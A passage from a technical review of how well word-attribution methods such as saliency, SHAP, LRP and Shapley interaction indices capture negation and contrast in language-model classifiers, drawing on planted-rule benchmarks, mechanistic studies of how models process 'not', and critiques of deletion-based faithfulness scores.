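The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single rule tokens into some of the original texts without changing their labels, so that one token alone would not be enough to predict the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts labelled entirely by a planted rule, every model trained on data with planted rules was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens were therefore sufficient and necessary for classifying these texts. Training on the planted rules lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

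The next table shows how many of the rule's tokens in short film reviews were among the top-scoring tokens. "Top-scoring" means the top one token under the single-token rule and the top two under the other rules.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (length) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
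| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Saliency was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on rules with two tokens. Its score of about 0.5 there is what it would get by finding only one token of each pair. Gradient times input found every one-token rule in the LSTM, but only 35% of the tokens for the context rule in long reviews. A method that passes a test with one-token rules may therefore fail when a rule needs two tokens.

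Saliency's success with BERT is of little use for negation, because these scores have no sign. Bastings and colleagues' test also doesn't measure whether an explanation connects the two tokens, so a method that treated them as independent pieces of evidence would get a perfect score. Each result comes from a single training run, so smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

Real shortcuts rarely determine the label every time. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name always came with positive labels and another's with negative ones. They then swapped names in the test reviews to measure the effect. When the names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, the name paired with negative labels lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the name paired with positive labels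 lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review in which the name and the label conflicted.

Swapping names also measures how strongly the prediction for each review depends on the name, so researchers can check the size of an attribution, and not just its rank, against that effect. Eshuijs and colleagues report that their attribution method, which traces the decisions of individual attention heads back to words, detects these names well. They designed it for models whose decision is triggered by an isolated name, which is nearly the opposite of combining "not" with "good".

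### Recovering the grammar of a small language

Jumelet and Zuidema tested methods that score pairs of features. They generated strings from simple grammars, made a corrupted copy of each with the smallest possible change, and trained small networks to tell the originals from the corrupted copies. They kept only networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test data, reasoning that such a network must have learned the grammar. Their published scores are for a one-layer LSTM with 20 units, and small transformers gave similar results.

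The grammar determines which symbols depend on each other. For each such symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the other symbols and noted where its true partner came. They rescaled the rank so that 1 means the partner had the highest interaction score and 0 means it had the lowest, then averaged over all symbols and strings:

average relative rank = (1/|I|) Σ R(Γᵢ)ⱼ / (N − 1)

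Here I is the set of true pairs, Γᵢ is the list of interaction scores for symbol i, R is the rank of partner j in that list (counting from the lowest score), and N is the length of the string. Random scores give about 0.5.

In the simplest language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical, whatever follows them. With a zero vector as the baseline, no method found the pair every time, and the Shapley interaction index scored 0.70. With baselines sampled from well-formed strings, the interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index, Integrated Hessians and group ablation all scored 1.00. Archipelago scored 0.24 with those baselines but 1.00 with corrupted strings as baselines.

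The harder language consists of properly nested round and square brackets, as in "([])()". One of its baselines replaces an absent bracket with the corresponding bracket of the other type, which gives matched brackets a larger joint effect than unmatched ones. Let v be 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise, and keep all other brackets in place. Replacing one bracket of a matched pair breaks the string, but replacing both turns "(" and ")" into "[" and "]" and leaves it well-formed, so the joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets that don't belong together, replacing both also breaks the string, so the joint effect is only 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

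Replacing brackets with a zero vector leaves gaps in the string, and the network never saw strings with gaps in training. Conditional sampling fills the gaps with brackets that fit the remaining ones. The table also includes results for RoBERTa, a larger model discussed below.

| Method | Brackets: zero vector | Brackets: swapped | Brackets: conditional sampling | RoBERTa: zero vector | RoBERTa: padding |
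|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.746 | 0.668 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – | – | – |

Changing only the baseline raised the index's score from near chance to perfect. On the more complex language, Archipelago never exceeded 0.554 with any baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail, but this is too strong, since both reached 1.00 on the simpler language with the right baseline.

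The zero-vector baseline again did badly on a third language, made of palindromes. The interaction index scored 0.472 with this baseline, 1.000 with several kinds of sampling and 0.933 with swapped symbols, so the best baseline depends on the language even when the grammars are this simple.

The network could have reached perfect accuracy by counting brackets instead of matching them, because Jumelet and Zuidema corrupted each string by changing one bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of "(" and ")" or of "[" and "]". But for a network that only counts, both ")" in "()()" are equally good partners for the first "(", so no method could have ranked the true partner first every time. The interaction index did so with swapped brackets, which is good evidence that the network had learned the nesting. It also means that a failure of the network doesn't explain why some methods missed the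 pairs.

Group ablation's perfect score is harder to understand. Swapping both brackets of a matched pair leaves the string well-formed, so the change that group ablation measures should be close to zero and smaller than for any other pair. The true partner can rank first only if the ranking treats small changes as strong interactions. The average relative rank also ignores the signs and sizes of scores, both of which matter for negation.

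### Do the results carry over?

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. They had no planted grammar for this task, so they used a parser and expected each word to interact most strongly with the word the parser attached it to. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, the parser attaches the first "the" to "sugar". They limited sentences to 14 tokens so that they could calculate the Shapley indices exactly.

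Group ablation with padding scored highest, at 0.757. The zero vector, a poor baseline on brackets, was now among the best. Sampling replacements had worked well on brackets, but here it reduced group ablation to about chance (0.518 and 0.491).

They suggest that either results on small languages don't predict results on real ones, or the results do carry over and RoBERTa relies less on this kind of grammatical structure than one would expect. The scores don't show which is right, because a low score could mean that the method missed an interaction or that there was none. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences (correlation −0.38), perhaps because each word could interact with more others.

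They call this the attribution generalisation problem and describe it as a key open problem. The difficulty also arises without the step from brackets to English. In Bastings and colleagues' tests, the best method changed between an LSTM and BERT even with the same data and rule.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, found a similar change between families of transformers. Their test uses about 29,000 samples from real text in which the model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The attributions explain the difference between the two forms' logits. The table gives the share of cases in which the verb's subject was among the two top-scoring tokens.

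| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.885 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.885 | 0.614 |
| Saliency | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.321 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

LRP treats the attention weights as constants, much as the earlier version treated an LSTM's gates, while AttnLRP propagates relevance through the attention weights. ALTI-Logit tracks how attention layers mix information between tokens but doesn't trace the feed-forward layers' contributions back to words. AttnLRP performed best on the Llama models and ALTI-Logit on the GPT-2 models, and Arras and colleagues don't yet know why.

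Saliency tied for first place on BERT-base, consistent with its success with BERT on planted shortcuts, but it was barely better than random on Llama. Anyone who chose it based on the BERT results would have got nearly useless heatmaps from the newer model. The comparison did not include Shapley values, LIME or integrated gradients.

This benchmark also corrected an error in an earlier one, which had taken the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer even when it belonged to a different verb. The error had lowered ALTI-Logit's published score. With the right subject, its score on the smallest GPT-2 model rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure based on the subject's rank.

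Arras and colleagues counted only sentences for which the model chose the correct verb form. A model can choose correctly for the wrong reason, for example because a nearby noun has the same number as the subject. Changing the subject from singular to plural and checking whether the model's choice of verb form changes too would show whether the model used the subject.

### Planted rules in larger language models

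Few planted tests use language models as large as recent ones, and none appears to plant a negation or "but" rule in such a model. *XAI-Units* includes a generator that inserts trigger words into texts for language models. It marks which words are triggers but doesn't specify how high they should score. The package also has tables of numbers in which one feature cancels another's effect, as a negation cue can, and it gives exact expected scores for these. A text version of those tables would come close to the missing test.

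*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) describes a benchmark for detecting interactions between attributes, built from the answers of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 8B to questions put to different personas. The starting data keeps the real effects of single attributes, such as gender identity, but contains no interactions. The researchers then add a known shift to every persona with a chosen combination of attributes. They use versions without a shift to measure how often a method reports an interaction that isn't there.

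Most tests of text attributions lack that control. But because the shift is in the collected answers rather than the models, the benchmark tests whether a method can find a pattern in data without testing whether it can explain how a model processes a sentence.

### A test with a planted negation

A planted negation rule could combine the strengths of these designs. In the example below, "blim" signals praise, "dorv" signals criticism and "zan" is the negation cue. The words are invented so that a model has no associations with them from pretraining. Each training text is a neutral sentence with some of these words inserted.

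| Planted words | Share labelled positive | Best logit |
|---|---|---|
| none, or "zan" alone | 50% | 0 |
| "blim" | 88% | 2 |
| "dorv" | 12% | −2 |
| "zan blim" | 12% | −2 |
| "zan dorv" | 88% | 2 |

The labels are deliberately noisy because if "blim" always meant positive, training would keep pushing its logit up, and no particular size would be correct. With 88% positive labels, the best logit is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The classifier should then behave like the earlier one that reverses "good".

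#### Closing off other solutions

If the four combinations with "blim" or "dorv" are equally common, a classifier that only adds word weights can get at most three of them right. To stop the model from memorising phrases, the data needs several cues and several sentiment words, with some pairings kept for the test. Other texts should have "zan" in a different clause from "blim" and keep the label they would have without "zan". Otherwise, a model could learn to reverse the label of any text that contains the cue.

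*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats a masking test as valid only if the model saw masked texts during training. The training data should therefore include copies of the texts with some of the planted words masked, labelled according to the words that remain. This gives "zan" next to a mask a well-defined expected logit of 0, where the model's output would otherwise be an untrained guess.

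A companion dataset can use the same words without any interaction. In it, "zan" always lowers the logit by 2, so "zan blim" has a logit of 0 and "zan dorv" has a logit of −4. Any joint effect that a method finds in a model trained on this data is a false positive.

#### Checking what the model learned

The model should give nearly every unseen pairing its usual label, while a model trained without the planted words should do no better than chance. The researcher should also measure the logits for all the combinations, including the masked ones. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), which uses tables of numbers instead of text, explains that an interaction can exist in the rule that produced the data or only in the fitted model. An explanation that doesn't match the rule may therefore be correct about a model that learned something else. If "blim" turns out to have a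 logit of 1.7 instead of 2, the expected attributions should be recalculated from 1.7.

Several training runs would show how much the scores vary by chance. If the model learned the rule exactly and masks stand in for absent words, the scores should be as follows.

| Score | "zan blim" | "zan dorv" | "zan blim", companion data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of "zan" | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Shapley value of the sentiment word | 0 | 0 | 2 |
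| Occlusion score of "zan" | −4 | 4 | −2 |
| Occlusion score of the sentiment word | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Joint score | −4 | 4 | 0 |

A different baseline changes these numbers. If an absent "blim" is replaced with "dorv", the equivalent of swapping brackets, the four texts needed for the joint score are "zan blim", "blim", "zan dorv" and "dorv". Their logits are −2, 2, 2 and −2, so the joint score is −2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −8. The Shapley values of both words are zero, so a heatmap would be blank even though the model's answer depends on both words.

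The same replacement works with real words. "Not good", "good", "not bad" and "bad" are all ordinary English, so a joint score calculated from them doesn't depend on how a classifier handles the fragment "not".

#### The same test for "but"

For contrast, an invented connective "plim" can mean that only the clause after it counts. A second connective, "krel", should make only the clause before it count, because a model could otherwise pass by always relying on the last clause. When "and" joins the clauses, their logits add up. In a sentence with "blim" before "plim" and "dorv" after it, the expected Shapley values are 1 for "blim", −1 for "plim" and −2 for "dorv". The occlusion score of "blim" is 0, and its joint score with "plim" is −2. This calculation requires a text with nothing readable after "plim" to have a logit of 0, so the training data must again include masked examples.

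#### What would count as failure

The researcher should choose criteria that suit what each method measures, and fix them before looking at any heatmaps. Shapley values, occlusion and the interaction indices follow from the model's outputs, so a wrong value means faulty software or too few samples. Gradients and relevance propagation use the model's internals, and no general formula gives the correct size of their scores. At a minimum, the score of "zan" should be negative in "zan blim" and positive in "zan dorv". The length of the gradient vector can't meet this criterion because it is never negative.

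A method said to detect interactions should give the pair a joint score with the right sign in both phrases. The score should be close to zero on the companion data and when "zan" and "blim" are in different clauses. "Close" can mean within the variation between training runs. Since the ranking of methods has changed from one architecture to another, a method should pass only if it succeeds on at least two architectures, one of them a current language model.

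Bastings and colleagues note that a planted rule can use existing words if the data contains no counterexamples. Planting a rule on "not" itself would look more realistic, but a pretrained model already has learned associations with "not". These would mix with the planted rule, so the expected scores would no longer be known.

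## Checks against mechanisms found inside trained language models

To learn how a pretrained model handles the real word "not", which tests with invented words can't show, researchers intervene on the model's internal parts and see which interventions change the output when a negation is present. From the results they piece together an account of the computation, which they can then compare with the word scores.

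These checks mostly rely on three concepts. Attention heads are the units of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another's. Activation patching replaces the values inside one part of the model with those from a run on a different text and measures how the output changes. It resembles occlusion inside the network, with the other text as the baseline. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which people can interpret.

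### How language models compute "not"

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt begins "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and its partner has "indeed" in place of "not". Both prompts are fluent, so the comparison avoids the problem of fragments created by masking. The six base models had about 7 billion parameters each and were trained only to predict text. In the table, "right shift" is the share of pairs in which the negation moved the logits towards the correct answer.

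| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Right shift | Accuracy, negated prompts, later attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

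In Llama-3.1-8B, early attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple linear test on the vector at that position detects almost perfectly whether the prompt contains a negation. Heads around layer 14 then carry the result to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. When Zhou and colleagues stopped these heads from drawing on the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply.

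To see what the heads carry, they identified which words the heads' output vectors make more or less likely. For "not gas", the promoted words included "solid", and for "not in Asia" they included "America". This suggests that the model builds a representation of "not Y". Some heads also suppressed words related to Y, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Using a language model as a judge, they found promoted words related to "not Y" for more than 80% of the prompts and suppressed words related to Y for more than 30%. They therefore consider constructing "not Y" more prominent than suppressing Y.

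The test behind the 80% figure was lenient, since the judge saw the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers and needed only one match to count a success. A model might promote "mammal" just because the answer should be an animal. Counting matches the same way on the positive prompts would show how often they occur without a negation.

Later attention heads work against both processes by promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not". Switching off attention from a chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues report results for the best layer in each model, so these gains are somewhat inflated. Even with attention switched off, accuracy stayed below 70%, so the promotion of associated words can explain only part of the failures.

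Yoon and colleagues traced the influence of "not" in questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", using newer models trained to follow instructions, mainly Gemma 3-12B. The direct route from "not" to the final position had little effect. Most of the influence first reached words such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and moved from there to the final position around layers 22 to 25. Subtracting the resulting change, which was similar across prompts, restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

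At the final position, some heads then draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads strengthen the general category, here cities, and certain neurons promote a default member of that category, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which answer the question excludes. These changes are weaker when the model wrongly repeats its original answer. For example, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model gave a suitable alternative, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer.

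Both accounts involve suppression, but they differ on where the alternative answer comes from. Zhou and colleagues find a representation specific to "not Y", while Yoon and colleagues find an existing bias toward certain answers. The two studies used different models, prompts and techniques, so both may be right. An attribution study therefore can't rely on a mechanism found in another model and would have to trace the mechanism in the model it is explaining.

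In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 Small with 12,000 pairs of template sentences. Their score is a target word's log probability after an affirmative beginning minus its log probability after the negated one. Patching pointed to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Setting these heads' outputs to zero raised the score on sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", but slightly lowered it on 360 natural sentence pairs. Switching off random heads had almost no effect.

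Al Mofael and colleagues interpret a higher score as weaker sensitivity to negation, which is questionable because a model unaffected by negation would score exactly zero. A model that assigned "jump" a lower probability after "cannot" than after "can" would have a positive score and count as a failure, even though the negation had changed its prediction. The experiment is good evidence that these heads matter, but it does little to show what they do.

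### What a faithful attribution would have to show

Suppose a model has to choose between "dog" and "frog" to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Three processes affect the logits of both words.

| Process | Words it needs | Logit of "dog" | Logit of "frog" | "Dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | "amphibian" | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| Construction | "not" and "amphibian" | +2 | 0 | +2 |
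| Suppression | "not" and "amphibian" | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The model wrongly answers "frog", although "not" moves the difference from −4 to −1. In the next table, the target is this difference, which is assumed to be 0 whenever "amphibian" is absent.

| | Shortcut on | Shortcut off |
|---|---|---|
| Output ("dog" minus "frog") | −1 | 3 |
| Occlusion score of "not" | 3 | 3 |
| Occlusion score of "amphibian" | −1 | 3 |
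| Shapley value of "not" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value of "amphibian" | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Joint score | 3 | 3 |

A faithful attribution has to show "not" pushing towards "dog" even though the answer is wrong, and trace the error to "amphibian". Switching off the shortcut should change only the score of "amphibian". Researchers could test this on a real model by calculating the scores with and without the later attention layers, although switching off whole layers would also disturb other processes.

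Single-word scores can again fail to show the competition between processes. If the shortcut added 1.5 to "frog" instead of 4, "amphibian" would have a Shapley value of zero, even though all three processes depend on that word.

Word scores also can't separate construction from suppression when the target is the difference between the logits, because both processes change that difference in the same direction. In this example, explaining each logit separately would distinguish them, giving a joint score of +2 for the "dog" logit and −1 for the "frog" logit. But in a real model, each process may well affect both logits.

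The traced routes also suggest which methods will miss "not". A heatmap of the attention paid by the last position would show almost no weight on "not", because the word acts mainly through "amphibian" or "the capital of". Yoon and colleagues found that "Spain" loses influence mainly because heads attend to it less, while the information stored at its position changes little. Methods that treat attention weights as constants, including a version of LRP, give "not" no credit for that shift in attention, much as Hao's version of LRP gave no credit to letters that only opened a gate.

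### Where a model stores the sentiment of a sentence

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models. They found a direction in the models' internal vectors that separates favourable from unfavourable words. They also found that the models collect sentiment information at neutral tokens, including commas, full stops and names.

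Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b prompts in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. They then swapped internal values between prompts with opposite preferences. Swapping the values for the whole phrase, including its comma, reduced the logit difference by 75%, compared with 38% for the words alone and 37% for the commas alone. In a version with full stops, swapping the values at the full stops had a 15% larger effect than swapping those at the preceding phrases once 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase.

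Tigges and colleagues found a similar result with film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%.

An attribution therefore has to distinguish a word from the position where the model stores information. The sentiment in "John hates parties," comes from "hates", even if the model later reads it from the comma's position. Deleting the comma from the text might not remove the sentiment, because the model may store it elsewhere. A score calculated from the input should mainly credit "hates", while a score calculated from vectors in a middle layer may correctly credit the comma. This kind of storage could also partly explain why punctuation and line breaks score highly in irony detectors.

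Negation also changes the sentiment a model stores for a word. In GPT-2 Small, the vector at "fail" in "You never fail" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. Tigges and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in 78% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on how they calculated the sentiment direction. The sample is small, but the result fits the finding that models move information about "not" to the word it modifies. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether a single direction is enough to represent sentiment, and compares descriptions of the same event that vary in sentiment and usage.

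### Word scores beside a traced mechanism

No published study seems to have compared word attributions with a traced mechanism for negation, contrast or irony in a classifier. The closest match, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), covers the suppression of names in GPT-2 Small. After "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the next word should be "Alice". Earlier patching experiments by Wang and colleagues showed that the second "Bob" activates heads that turn later heads' attention away from "Bob". The second "Bob" therefore weakens the effect of another word, as "not" does.

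One might expect the second "Bob" to get a negative score when the target is "Bob". But models also tend to copy names they have just read, which pushes the score up. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the sentences with controls in which no name repeats, and calculated how much of the usual copying credit disappears:

share erased = (A − B) / (A − C)

A is the score of an unrepeated name when it is the target, B is the score of the repeated name when it is the target, and C is the score of the unrepeated name when a different name is the target. Each score is a percentage of the total positive attribution.

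| Method | A | B | C | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | 2.1 | −4.3 | 0.89 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 73.9 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| UNPACK, Chen and colleagues' method | 23.9 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 1.09 |
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | undefined |

The repeated name has a positive score with every method, so a test that required a negative score would have failed them all. Comparing the scores with controls reveals the suppression in three of the methods. Information Flow Routes can't measure suppression this way because its scores don't depend on which word is the target.

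LRP with constant attention weights shows less suppression than AttnLRP, as expected if the suppression works by redirecting attention. But Chen and colleagues warn that nobody knows the correct size of these scores, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

They also show why a contribution differs from a causal effect. Parts of the model's first layer scored high on every prompt, including controls with no name to suppress. The parts that patching had linked to the task scored much lower on the controls. An equivalent test for negation would compare each part's score when the text contains "not" with its score when the text contains "indeed" instead.

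Miao and Kan's *Discursive Circuits* (2025) traced how a fine-tuned GPT-2 medium responds to connecting words, including those that signal contrast, such as "but". After "Bob is hungry, so", the model should choose "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it should choose "the canteen is closed". For most types of connection, about 0.2% of the links between the model's parts were enough to recover around 90% of its preference for the correct ending. Miao and Kan didn't calculate attribution scores for words. Choosing an ending also differs from judging a review, which depends on how much the clause before "but" still counts.

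### SHAP compared with direct intervention

Xie and Al-Moubayed scored internal features instead of words. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe layer 7 of GPT-2 Small with 32,768 features. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and explained the probes with SHAP. To measure a feature's causal effect, they changed it inside GPT-2 and recorded the difference between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

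For the more complex probe, the sizes of SHAP scores and causal effects had a correlation of 0.28 across 116 features. For direction, the correlation was −0.16, not significantly different from zero. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement among attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the causes.

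A feature can help the probe predict sentiment even if GPT-2 hardly uses it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful", so the weak correlations don't prove that SHAP explained the probe wrongly. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured effects on GPT-2 because researchers usually present such scores as explanations of the language model.

They also tested attribution methods on 100 minimal pairs in which they knew what changed the sentiment. They either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a sentiment clause to the end of a neutral sentence. An attribution method should then give higher scores to the features that the edit changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

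| Edit | GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction | AUROC of SHAP | Correlation with causal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inserted | 70% | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Sentiment deleted | 77% | 0.520 | 0.254 |

SHAP identified the features affected by an insertion fairly well, but it did hardly better than chance at identifying those affected by a deletion. GPT-2 did respond to the deletions, so the failure isn't simply due to edits that had no effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect.

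There are two other possible reasons. After a deletion, the features for the missing word are mostly inactive, so they receive little credit in the scores for the shortened sentence. Position may also matter, because an inserted clause is always at the end, next to the token whose features the probe reads, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. Deleting the inserted clauses would show whether the type of edit (insertion or deletion) or its position matters more.

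The asymmetry is a reason to explain the sentence that contains the negation cue, because a heatmap of "The film is good" cannot show what adding "not" would do. But these edits involved sentiment words, so the test doesn't measure how well SHAP would handle "not" itself.

### How far to trust the internal accounts

Interventions on internal parts also need a baseline. Al Mofael and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with zeros, which the later layers may never have received as input in training. Zhou and colleagues instead restricted the heads' attention to the first token and the current one, because these two tokens already received 64% to 80% of the last position's attention. Tigges and colleagues note that other parts of a model may compensate for a missing one, so a small effect doesn't prove that a part was unimportant.

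The ground truth can also depend on the methods it is supposed to test. Patching every part separately takes one run per part, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, a technique called attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a version that averages gradients along a straight line between two inputs, as integrated gradients do. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with LRP. These estimates save much computation, but *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) discusses several known ways attribution patching fails.

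Miao and Kan used gradient estimates to choose connections, and Yoon and colleagues used them to choose neurons, which they then tested by intervening. The interventions are essential because, if integrated gradients produced both the word scores and the account of the model's internal mechanism, the two could agree because they shared an error.

The accounts of these mechanisms are also incomplete. Zhou and colleagues inspected features by hand for about 20 prompts, and in eight of those prompts they found features that clearly promoted "not Y". Yoon and colleagues took cases where the model had repeated its original answer and strengthened the processes they had identified, but the model still gave that answer 57.6% of the time. When a word score conflicts with such an account, either may be wrong.

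Most of this work concerns next-word prediction in models that read from left to right, where information about "not" has to move forward to "good". A BERT classifier reads in both directions, so information about "good" can also move back to "not", and the classifier may handle negation quite differently. Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit cues such as "not" and "cannot", leaving out words such as "unhappy" and "seldom".

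Researchers cannot yet give complete accounts of large models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proven difficult and that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. The team now gives more priority to work that can help with safety within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind.

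*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters without first using a sparse autoencoder to separate their functions. But checking the attribution score of "not" requires only a reliable account of how one classifier handles one construction, which is a much smaller task than giving a complete account of a model.

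## Why faithfulness scores on ordinary text do not settle the question

Most researchers who propose an attribution method have no planted rule or traced mechanism to compare it with, so they run the method on ordinary text and calculate a score that they take as a measure of faithfulness. Several scores are commonly used, and they often rank different methods first. The scores work especially poorly when words interact.

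### Deletion tests on two words

The most common tests remove words from the text. A deletion curve shows the probability of the predicted class as the tester removes words one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve counts as good. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds words in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly.

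*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two measures for a rationale, the set of words that an explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction's probability when the rationale is removed, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale remains, and a small fall is good because it suggests that the rationale alone is enough for the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

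The classifier that reverses "good" shows what can go wrong. It gives "not good" a logit of −2 for "positive", so it assigns "negative" a probability of 88%.

| Words removed | Logit | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.88 | – |
| "not" | 2 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| "good" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| both | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Removing "not" moves the logit by 4, but removing "not good" moves it by only 2. Comprehensiveness is therefore twice as high for "not" as for "not good", although the classifier needed both words. Sufficiency is better for "not good", because keeping both words loses nothing and keeping only "not" loses 0.38.

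The order of removal matters just as much. If "not" is removed first, the probability falls to 0.12 and then rises back to 0.50, and the area under the curve is 0.40. If "good" is removed first, the area is 0.60. A method could reasonably rate the two words as equally important, since the reversal depends on both. Its deletion score would then depend on how the software breaks ties. Testers also often remove a fifth of the words at once, so the length of the review can determine whether "not" and "good" disappear together.

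A deletion curve uses only the order of the scores. In this example, contextual decomposition, Shapley values and occlusion score the word "good" at +2, 0 and −2 respectively, but all three rank "not" as the stronger evidence for "negative", so their curves are identical. The test can't even show whether the score for "good" has the right sign.

A better deletion score also does not mean that a heatmap describes its classifier better. The same Shapley values describe the classifier that adds 0 and −2 better than the one that reverses "good". But the area, where lower is better, is 0.60 for the adding classifier and 0.40 for the reversing one.

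### Choosing the winner by choosing the replacement

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three errors of reasoning in tests of attribution. One is to treat an attribution method as the ground truth for other methods. Occlusion, for example, is an attribution method that deletes a word and measures the change. A deletion test does the same, so it partly measures how closely a method resembles occlusion.

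To demonstrate this, Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Occlusion deletes a word, Marg replaces it with words that BERT considers likely, and HEDGE replaces everything except the phrase it is scoring with padding. They then changed how the test altered the text. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words | Test pads the unimportant words |
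|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it, so anyone who proposes a new method can find a respectable-looking measure on which that method ranks first.

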